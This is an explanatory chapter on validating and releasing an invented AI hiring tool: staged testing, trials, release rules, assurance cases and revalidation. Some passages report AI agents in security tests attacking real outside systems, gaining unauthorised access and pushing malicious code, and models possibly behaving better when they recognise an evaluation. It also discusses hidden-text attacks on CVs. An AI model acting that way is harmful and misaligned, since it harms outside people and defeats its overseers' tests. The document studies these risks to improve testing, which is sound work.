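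The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that recruiters catch the same share of errors whatever the cause. Suppose 50 of the tool's 100 wrong rejections happen because the extraction software drops a page, and the recruiter's screen shows the same incomplete text. Recruiters cannot catch those 50 errors. If they reverse 40% of the other 50 rejections, they reinstate 20 people instead of 40, and the shortlist contains 875 qualified people before any file loss. A trial that planted errors only in complete files would miss this problem. Showing recruiters the original file would remove this shared source of error.

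Workload can also link failures. If the tool breaks down in a busy week, recruiters must read more files with less time for each, and rates measured on a normal day no longer apply. Multiplying the rates for separate parts gives a useful estimate for planning, but the team has to run the parts together to check it.

### Three stages before anyone relies on the tool

Testers start with integration tests, connecting the parts a few at a time and sending prepared applications through them. Each application has a unique number, so testers can count how many arrive at each hand-off, compare the extracted text with the original, and check that every recommendation appears beside the right name. If the converter loses 3% of files at random, a sample of 99 that resembles real uploads has a 95% chance of including at least one loss (1 − 0.97⁹⁹). These tests need few resources and make faults easy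 to locate, but they show little about how the system handles a full day's workload or how people respond to it.

The next stage is a simulated full run with induced failures. Recruiters work through a day's applications on a test copy of the complete system while testers disrupt the work, for example by freezing the tool at eleven o'clock, filling the disk that stores the logs, submitting one application twice, or sending home the person who is supposed to start the fallback. Reliability tests with injected faults examine how the software responds. In this run, testers also record how long staff take to notice each failure, whether they start the fallback, and whether they can account for every application afterwards.

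A fallback also needs enough staff. At two minutes a file, checking the tool's rejections takes a recruiter a little over an hour a day. If reading an application without the tool takes ten minutes, the 40 that arrive each day would take six hours and 40 minutes. A plan that gives this work to the same recruiter may create a backlog on the first day. The simulation can expose that problem, but it can't show how often the tool will break down. Staff who know about the exercise will also probably be more alert than usual.

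In silent running, also called shadow mode, the tool processes real applications as they arrive, but nobody sees its recommendations and every decision still comes from the existing process. This is the first stage with real input, and a bad recommendation cannot hurt an applicant. Four weeks would provide about 800 applications, about 80 of them from qualified people, and a 3% loss would show up as about 24 missing files. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model this way. At Rite Aid, a silent run could have revealed that the system was matching one face in 130 stores before any employee approached a customer.

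Nobody reacts to the tool's output during silent running, so the test provides no evidence about automation bias or changed habits. The employer also learns little about applicants that both the tool and the existing process reject, because it never interviews them. Experienced recruiters should therefore judge a random sample of those applications separately.

### Pilots and controlled trials

In a supervised pilot, a few recruiters use the tool for real vacancies, and a second person checks every decision before a letter goes out. The employer can now see how recruiters use the recommendations, such as whether they read to the end of the list. But recruiters who volunteer may be keener on the tool than their colleagues, and they may take less care because they know someone else will check. Without a comparison group, the employer also can't tell whether an improvement on last year's shortlists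 came from the tool or from better applicants.

A controlled trial assigns cases at random to the new process or the old one. It is the best way to find out whether the tool improves results, but it needs many cases. Suppose the old process finds 85% of qualified applicants and the new one finds 89.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the employer would need about 860 qualified applicants in each group. With 1,000 qualified applicants a year, the trial would take more than 20 months. Assigning whole vacancies at random would stop recruiters from mixing the two methods, but would usually require even more applicants. Several employers could shorten the trial by running it together.

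MASAI, a large Swedish breast-screening trial, tested AI within a working process. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

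*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and it narrowly met that criterion.

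The AI arrangement detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with the same specificity of 98.5%. This evidence of higher sensitivity is stronger than the evidence for the "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline. There were 82 such cases with the AI arrangement and 93 with standard reading, but the difference could be due to chance.

In these results, how much AI appears to help depends on where the test ends. The AI group had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women detected at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. This suggests that, without AI, most of the additional cancers would have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early may still help those women, but the results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

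MASAI tested one arrangement of software and radiologists, so its results don't justify using the same software to replace both readers. The trial also took nearly five years, from the first women joining in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026. The seller of a hiring tool might replace its language model several times in that period. For such a tool, repeated silent running and a short trial shared by several employers would be more practical, although they would leave more uncertainty about rare or delayed harm.

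### Qualification in regulated manufacturing

Makers of medical devices use a similar sequence when they introduce automated inspection. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes three steps, called qualifications, and discusses how they would apply to AI that looks for defects in the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers.

| Step | What the manufacturer checks | Nearest equivalent for the hiring tool |
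|---|---|---|
| Installation qualification | Correct equipment, software versions and calibration | The employer has the version that the seller tested, with the same file converter and settings |
| Operational qualification | Valid outputs and proper records under the expected operating conditions | Integration tests and simulated full runs |
| Performance qualification | Repeatable, consistent results in normal production | Silent running and a supervised pilot |

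Software teams can easily overlook the first step. If the seller has 50 customers, each may connect the tool to a different applicant database, and tests at one customer provide little evidence about the other 49 connections.

Manufacturers must also validate an inspection process if no later inspection can verify its output. By that standard, a hiring tool's rejections need the strictest tests when nobody reviews them. Zanon Diaz and colleagues recommend choosing test units so that 25% to 50% are defective, including borderline cases and, if necessary, artificial defects. This is similar to planting errors for recruiters to find.

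For high-risk inspections, they give typical targets of 99% reliability and 95% confidence, with no missed defects allowed. Meeting these targets takes 299 tests, the same number as in the earlier example of applications that must not disappear.

The comparison has limits. Unlike pacemaker parts, CVs change in response to the inspection, because applicants rewrite them to suit a hiring tool. Zanon Diaz and colleagues consider only models that stay fixed after release and are fully revalidated if the manufacturer retrains them, but a seller that rents a language model from another company may not control when the model changes. Performance qualification also has no comparison group, so a new inspection process can pass without being better than the old one.

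### Whether test results predict real use

Even a careful test can produce different results from ordinary use. NIST examined this in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: describing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, with 51 people trying to make them fail, and with 19 people using them realistically (participant numbers from Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Branching Out*).

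NIST (2025) published example scores for one application per task. The scores combine ratings by trained annotators with participants' opinions, where available. They range from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. The overall score is the worst of the three.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Attackers | Ordinary users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
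| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Scripted prompts made the trip planner and the television guide look less risky than ordinary use did, but they made the meal planner look much riskier. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model performed poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts did not resemble real use.

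The first reason can explain only part of the gap, because annotators also scored the meal planner lower on its conversations with ordinary users (3.56) than on its replies to scripted prompts (6.30). The users gave it 2.03. The script is a more likely cause. It contained only eight prompts for this task, and one asked for hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

The pilot was small, and NIST had not yet worked out how to express the uncertainty in the scores, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the applications. The realistic tests also ended with a conversation and a questionnaire. Testers said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but a whole-process test would have checked what they ate and whether they arrived. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that field tests are less vulnerable than benchmarks to leaked test data, because it is hard to predict what thousands of testers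 will type. The pilot had only 19 testers, so this advantage was smaller. In September 2026 NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for evaluations of this kind. ARIA is not a certification programme, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes, so a supplier cannot use it as an endorsement.

A newer problem is that some models show signs of recognising a test, which can make results hard to interpret. They may mention an evaluation in their written reasoning, for instance, or behave better when a situation looks artificial. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked real targets during a security test, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about whether improved training or awareness of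 being evaluated explains the difference. If awareness explains it, the newer models could behave worse in real use than in the test.

The opposite mistake is to excuse bad behaviour because the model treated the situation as a simulation. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the security test in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated could make the same mistake after release.

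These findings come from agents in security tests and do not show that a CV-screening model behaves differently when someone tests it. The seller can easily check this by reprocessing applications from the silent run in the test environment and comparing the recommendations. If they differ by more than repeated runs normally do, something about the test environment is affecting the model. Obvious signs of a test, such as applicants called "Test Person 7", are easy to remove.

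### Keeping tests away from real people

The more realistic a test is, the more ways it can affect people outside it. In July 2026 AISI ran a computer-security exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet in ten of those runs. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The runs had no dedicated live monitoring, so AISI discovered the problem through its general security monitoring. It found no resulting harm, partly because a software maintainer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted.

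Other tests had similar failures. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to the instructions, the simulation had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

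AISI (2026) has since concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's security tests. AISI is also introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, and extra checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way, because some of the July instructions had wrongly led agents to think this was impossible.

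A test of the hiring tool could harm people even without an attack by the model. If a simulated run used the employer's live email server, it could send rejection letters to hundreds of real applicants. The testers should use a separate database, invented applicants and email addresses that they control, and block every outside connection that the test doesn't need. Before the run, they should check that the block works by trying to send a message through it, rather than rely on the displayed setting. One person should watch the run and have the authority to stop it. A silent run needs live applications, so the employer should give the tool a read-only copy and no way to change a decision or contact an applicant.

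## Deciding on release and repeating the tests after changes

After testing, the seller of the invented shortlisting tool has results for accuracy, reliability, security, human oversight and the whole process. Someone must then use these five results to decide whether to release the tool. The validation plan should include the rule for making that decision, alongside the pass marks for each test.

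### An average or separate minimums

Suppose the tool scores 0.95 for accuracy, 0.90 for reliability, 0.40 for security, 0.85 for human oversight and 0.87 for the whole process, each on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are invented, like all those for the tool. The average is 0.79. If the seller releases any tool that averages at least 0.75, this one goes on sale even though it failed on security. With the other scores unchanged, security could drop to 0.18 before the average fell below 0.75.

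Giving security more weight makes the tool fail only if that weight exceeds 29% of the total, with the other four dimensions sharing the rest equally. A seller who knew the scores could set the weight at 25%, which sounds strict, and the tool would still pass. Even the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together), which penalises low scores more heavily, is 0.76.

Averaging is the wrong way to combine these results, because a good result on one dimension doesn't make up for a bad one on another. An applicant who loses a place to someone who hid text in a CV isn't helped by the tool's accuracy on honest files. Article 15 doesn't allow this kind of offsetting either.

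The alternative is to set a separate minimum for each dimension and release the tool only if it meets all of them. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes such a rule for high-risk systems, with minimums for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Where safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to exceed the minimum. Saparning would allow weighted averages for low-risk administrative uses. The paper compares the stricter rule to aviation, where missing documents can ground a mechanically sound aircraft. The proposal comes from a single author, and its value is in the decision rule, since it is still hard to measure something like "alignment" on a scale from 0 to 100.

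An average is still useful for choosing between tools that have all met the minimums.

### What separate minimums cost

Good systems sometimes fail tests by chance. If an adequate tool passes each of five independent tests with probability 0.9, it passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. A seller that required all five passes would hold back an adequate tool about 41% of the time, and employers and applicants would lose whatever benefit it offered.

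If the tests are not independent, the probability is between 50% and 90%. It is highest when the same bad luck affects every test, such as when all five use one unusual batch of applications.

The seller can reduce false failures by testing more cases. An adequate tool needs about a 98% chance of passing each test to pass the whole set 90% of the time. If a test requires the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 85%, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% has about a 91% chance of passing with 500 qualified test applicants, and about a 98% chance with 700. Lowering the pass mark would also reduce false failures, but it would let worse tools through.

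Another option is to allow one repeat of any failed test, on fresh cases. An adequate tool then has a 99% chance of passing each test and a 95% chance of passing all five. The repeat also raises a bad tool's chance of passing a test it should fail, for example from 5% to almost 10%. The seller can bring this back to 5% by making each attempt stricter, but only if it plans the repeat before testing.

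### Why extra tests do not make wrongful release more likely

If a tool must pass every test, the seller doesn't need to make each test stricter to account for the number of tests. With five tests, for example, each can have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad tool, and the seller doesn't need to divide that 5% by five. Statisticians usually do become stricter when they run many tests, because each test is another chance for a false result.

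A release is wrongful here if the tool falls short on at least one dimension. Suppose the tool falls short on security, and such a tool has at most a 5% chance of passing the security test. The seller will release the tool only if it passes all five tests. Its chance of passing all five can't exceed its chance of passing the security test, so the chance of a wrongful release is at most 5%. This holds however many tests the seller adds, and whether or not the tests are independent.

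The usual correction for multiple tests is necessary when a tool can be released after passing any one of them. With five tests, a tool that was bad on every dimension would then have a 23% chance of release (1 − 0.95⁵). If the tool must pass every test, the correction would only make adequate tools fail more often.

The 5% limit applies to the chance that any one bad tool passes. The share of released tools that are bad can be much higher. Suppose sellers submit 100 tools and only ten are adequate. About six of the ten would pass, along with up to four or five of the 90 bad ones, so more than 40% of the released tools could be inadequate. The limit also assumes that each test measures what it should. A vulnerable tool may pass every time if the security test omits hidden text.

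### Trade-offs between dimensions

A change that improves one result can make another worse. For example, the detector catches 90% of the 50 applications with hidden instructions and flags 2% of the honest ones. The seller could make it stricter, so that it catches 98% but flags 8% of the honest ones.

| | Original detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 50 | 45 | 49 |
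| Honest applications flagged, out of 9,950 | 199 | 796 |
| Hours a year spent on false alarms, at ten minutes each | 33 | 133 |
| Time left to check each rejection, if total hours stay the same | 120 seconds | 79 seconds |

The stricter detector catches four more attacks but takes another 100 hours of the recruiter's time. If the employer doesn't pay for extra hours, they come out of the 288 hours set aside for checking the tool's 8,650 rejections. Suppose that, with less time for checks, the recruiter reverses only 25% of the wrong rejections instead of 40%. The employer would then stop four more cheats but lose 15 more qualified people, and a security team that looked only at its own results would miss that loss and call the change an improvement.

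Adding alerts can also reduce the attention a recruiter gives each one. Suppose the tool marks its least confident rejections for a closer look. If it marks 10% of applications, or four a day, the marked files include 50 of the 100 wrong rejections, and the recruiter examines them well enough to catch 90% of those errors, which rescues 45 people. If it marks half of all applications, or 20 a day, the marked files include 90 of the wrong rejections, but the recruiter skims them and catches only 40%, which rescues 36. These rates are invented, but Anthropic's paid testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

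To find such effects, the seller has to measure all the dimensions on the same version, with the same settings and staffing. It can then discard every setting that misses a minimum and choose among the rest by weighing the harms openly. If no setting meets all the minimums, the seller needs to improve the tool's design.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that the tool is fit for use, which a set of scores alone doesn't provide. It starts with a main claim, such as "this tool is fit to recommend applicants for English-language office jobs at this employer, with a recruiter deciding every case". The provider divides this claim into smaller ones until test results can support each one, and records the remaining doubts.

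Suppose the seller has repaired the security weakness and tested again. Part of its assurance case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finds qualified applicants | It recommended 90% of them | It recommended only 60% of those who trained abroad |
| Recommendations are consistent | 276 of 300 applications got the same result in five runs | The other 24 may have something in common |
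| Hidden text doesn't change a rejection | 299 attacks failed | The testers may have repeated a few methods |
| Recruiters catch wrong rejections | They reversed 40 of 100 planted ones | They knew they were in a trial |
| Qualified people reach the shortlist | 868 of 1,000 did | File conversion still loses 3% of applications |

The case should also explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. The 299 failed attacks support the third claim only if the testers attacked the version that the seller will release, using methods that a real applicant could use.

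The provider can resolve a doubt with more evidence, accept it for a stated reason, or turn it into a condition of release. The first doubt in the table is too serious to accept. The seller could repair the model, or release it on condition that a recruiter, without seeing a recommendation, reads every application from someone who trained abroad. Reading those 1,000 applications would take 167 hours a year at ten minutes each. The employer would also have to test that the software identifies these applicants correctly.

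The main weakness of an assurance case is that its writer usually knows the desired conclusion and looks for evidence to support it. This happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown for decades. The work had become a paperwork exercise and missed serious fire risks.

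Saparning proposes storing every document with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint, so that nobody can alter the evidence afterwards. This would stop a seller from rewriting a failed result, but not from commissioning an easy test. A better protection is to pay someone to argue against releasing the tool, with access to all the results and the same time to prepare as those arguing for release. The seller should then publish its answers to the objections as part of the assurance case.

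### Who should judge

The provider of a hiring tool judges for itself whether the evidence is sufficient. Under Article 43, as published by the European Commission, the provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system, or the market surveillance authority if the police, immigration or asylum services will use it.

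Unfinished standards therefore push providers of biometric systems towards outside assessment, while providers of hiring systems still assess themselves, but with less guidance.

A provider that assesses its own system knows that system best and can test every update on the day it arrives, but it loses money if it decides against release. An outside assessor has less to lose from a failed result, and one that sees many products can recognise a weak test. However, it is not fully independent, because the provider usually pays it. It may also see only the documents that the provider has prepared, and approve a version that the provider replaces a month later.

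The case of Epic's sepsis model supports doing some outside testing, because independent results contradicted Epic's figures for the first version and roughly matched them for the second. A hospital could not have known from Epic's figures alone which version would perform as reported.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and other Annex III systems without a new law. Article 43(6) requires it to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. That capacity is limited, as the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Few bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once.

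Until capacity grows, the seller could hire outsiders for the tests where its interests matter most. Outside attackers and an independent reviewer of the oversight trial would probably be more useful than a second calculation of statistical accuracy.

### The cost objection

All this testing costs money, and Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, though she gives no cost figures. She argues that the 2026 amendments moved the deadlines without fixing the underlying problems, so a provider waiting for a standard may still be waiting when the new date arrives. She also objects that one set of standards must cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and that complicated and uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time, which may leave people's rights less well protected.

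In the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It estimated that the time users spent on human oversight would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

These figures look low for the hiring example. The planted-error trial takes 20 recruiters for one week, including the comparison group. At an invented cost of €1,200 per recruiter per week, it would cost €24,000, more than the Commission's upper estimate for compliance and verification together. The 288 hours a year of checking the tool's rejections would cost about €8,600, slightly above the Commission's range. The Act doesn't explicitly require a trial of that size, so a provider could spend less and have weaker evidence.

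The European Union's 2026 regulation states that the burden has been "heavier than expected" and attributes this to the late standards and national authorities. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of changes, including rules on privacy and cookies, so it is not an estimate of what high-risk testing costs.

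The amendments let smaller companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and let some follow a simpler version of the quality management system. Suppliers of AI models must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider of a high-risk system, so a small seller may not have to guess how a model works. The finished system must still reach the same level of protection. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

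An organisation also has to compare the cost of testing with the number of people affected. The €24,000 trial costs €2.40 per applicant in its first year if spread over 10,000 applicants. A seller with 50 customers can divide the cost of accuracy and security tests among them, but the cost of testing oversight is harder to share because oversight depends on each workplace. Testing can also save money, for example when a whole-process test shows that repairing a file converter would help as many applicants as halving the model's wrong rejections.

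These replies work less well for a small company with one customer, which may have to abandon a useful product. They also don't answer Raposo's complaint about uncertainty. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon defends good regulation by arguing that businesses invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. He was writing about data rules, but the AI Act does poorly by that standard while nobody knows what level of robustness is "appropriate". Publishing minimum tests for common uses such as CV screening would reduce the uncertainty without weakening the protection.

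### Staged release and Utah's acne pilot

A provider can release an AI system in stages, starting with few users and close supervision, then relaxing the supervision as evidence accumulates. A pilot before release can use the same safeguards, but in a staged release the supervision continues while the product is on sale.

In October 2026 the US state of Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot is limited to treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review decisions after they take effect,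 and beyond that they check a weekly sample.

The number of patients in each stage limits what it can show. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit is about 0.6%. An error that harms one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. These calculations assume that the physicians notice every serious error, but research on automation bias shows that experts often miss an AI's mistakes.

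A weekly sample detects large changes better than small ones. If physicians check 20 cases a week (an invented number) and the error rate jumps to 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. If it rises to 0.5%, the chance is under 10%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) contains several other safeguards:

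- It lasts 12 months and allows only the services described in the company's proposal.
- Any change to the proposal, which includes the safety protocol, needs written approval signed by all the parties.
- The company's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical harm caused by the AI's outputs.
- The company may share data with outside auditors vetted by the state, with patients' identities removed.

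The agreement also says that it is not a state endorsement. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office explains that it must work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant such an agreement.

People have disagreed about the safeguards in an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

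The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each such agreement is "a controlled test" of safety and governance. Hooper Lundy adds that reviewers who compared the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians rated the reported incidents as no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. This is encouraging for the cases reviewed so far, but showing whether patients do better than they would with an ordinary renewal would require a comparison group.

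The seller of the hiring tool could use the same structure. A second recruiter might check every decision on the first 500 applications before any letter goes out, then review the next 2,000 within a week, while there is still time to invite anyone the tool wrongly rejected. The plan should also set an error limit for each stage, and the seller should move on only if the results are within it, however many applications have been checked.

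### What reopens validation

A validation result applies to one version of a system, used for one purpose under certain conditions. Four kinds of events can make the result outdated.

**Drift** is a gradual change in the inputs or in the right answers. If most applicants begin using AI to write their CVs, those of unqualified applicants may start to look like those of qualified ones. If the employer begins to value different skills, the same CV may deserve a different recommendation.

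When a supplier updates the language model inside a tool, the tool can make different errors and react differently to attacks, even if the seller's own code is unchanged. The seller's written agreement with the supplier should therefore require notice before an update and allow time to test it while the old version is still available.

**A new use**, such as choosing staff for redundancy, needs evidence of its own.

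An incident is evidence that some claim in the assurance case may be false. If a rejected applicant proves that the tool ignored half of a CV, the seller should reproduce the fault, search the logs for similar cases and find out why its tests missed it. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

Providers need monitoring particularly to detect drift, which happens without any announcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, a provider must actively collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with all the requirements, including those on security and human oversight. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin for hiring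 tools.

Monitoring only the number of recommendations can miss serious problems. The shortlisting tool normally recommends 1,350 applicants a year. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would recommend 800 qualified applicants instead of 900. If it also recommended 550 unqualified applicants instead of 450, the total would still be 1,350.

The seller can instead run two regular checks. The first runs the tool every month on the same set of already judged applications, which reveals changes in the tool but not in the applicants. Detecting changes in the applicants requires the second check, in which experienced recruiters judge a sample of new applications without seeing the tool's recommendations.

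The second check needs a well-chosen sample. If recruiters examined 50 random rejections a month, they would expect to find only about seven wrong ones in a year. If the error rate doubled, they would expect to find about 14, so the increase could go unnoticed for months. They would find more errors by concentrating on rejections in which the tool had low confidence. They should still include some random ones, because high-confidence rejections can also be wrong.

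### Substantial modification and planned changes

Some changes, which the Act calls substantial modifications, require a new conformity assessment as well as new tests. These are changes after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires the new assessment even if the same customer keeps using the modified system. Recital 128, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

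It is less clear whether the law requires a new assessment after a routine update to a supplier's language model. That depends on whether the update affects compliance, which the seller can't know without retesting.

An employer that substantially modifies the shortlisting tool, for instance by adapting it to select staff for redundancy, becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. The original seller must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give the employer access for testing.

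For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The shortlisting tool doesn't learn from each application, so this exception does not cover it directly. But the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, and the seller could argue that this covers model updates made under a detailed plan. That argument would be weak if the seller had written only "we may install newer models", because nobody could have assessed the effects in advance.

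US medical device law has a more developed version of this idea. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

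For the hiring tool, such a plan might allow the seller to retrain the model every three months on new applications, but only for the same types of job. It would name the tests, the minimum results and the person who can restore the old version. The plan lets the seller repair faults quickly, but it works only if someone examines it critically at the start, and under self-assessment that person may be the seller's own employee.

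The exemption for hiring tools already on sale before 2 December 2027 ends when a tool's design changes significantly, so a seller could delay a valuable improvement to keep it. An employer can counter this by requiring the tests in its contract, whether or not the tool is exempt.

### Which tests to repeat

After each change, the seller can decide which tests to repeat by identifying which claims in the assurance case depend on the part that changed. Repeating every test each time would be slow and expensive, but repeating only the accuracy test would miss many new faults.

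| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Accuracy by group and job type, repeated runs, known and adaptive attacks, integration tests, and an oversight trial if the errors or stated reasons have changed |
| New file converter | Integration tests, damaged and converted files, hidden-text attacks, and losses by group |
| New screen or new style of reasons | Oversight trial, and a check that each recommendation appears beside the right name |
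| Drift in applications | Accuracy on recent applications by group, and whether stated confidence still matches results |
| New type of job, language or purpose | The whole validation plan, starting with the list of harms |
| Less time or fewer recruiters | Oversight trial and a simulated failure of the tool |
| Newly published attack | Security tests, then accuracy and false alarms after any repair |
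| Incident | The test that should have caught it, then every test affected by the repair |

For a model update, the seller should run the old and new versions on the same applications and compare individual results, because gains and losses can cancel out in the totals. If 60 qualified people moved from recommended to rejected and 60 other qualified people moved from rejected to recommended, sensitivity would be the same, even if most of those newly rejected had trained abroad.

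Frequent retesting also makes false failures more common. If the supplier updates its model four times a year and each update requires five independent tests, the tool faces 20 tests a year. An adequate tool with a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 12% chance of passing all 20. With a 98% chance on each test, the chance of passing all 20 rises to 67%. A seller that expects frequent updates should therefore invest early in larger test sets.

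The seller also needs new test cases. If developers adjust the tool after each round and repeat the test on the same applications, they will gradually fit it to those applications, and its scores will rise faster than its real performance. The seller can keep the old set for comparing versions, but should base each release decision on recent applications that the developers have not seen.
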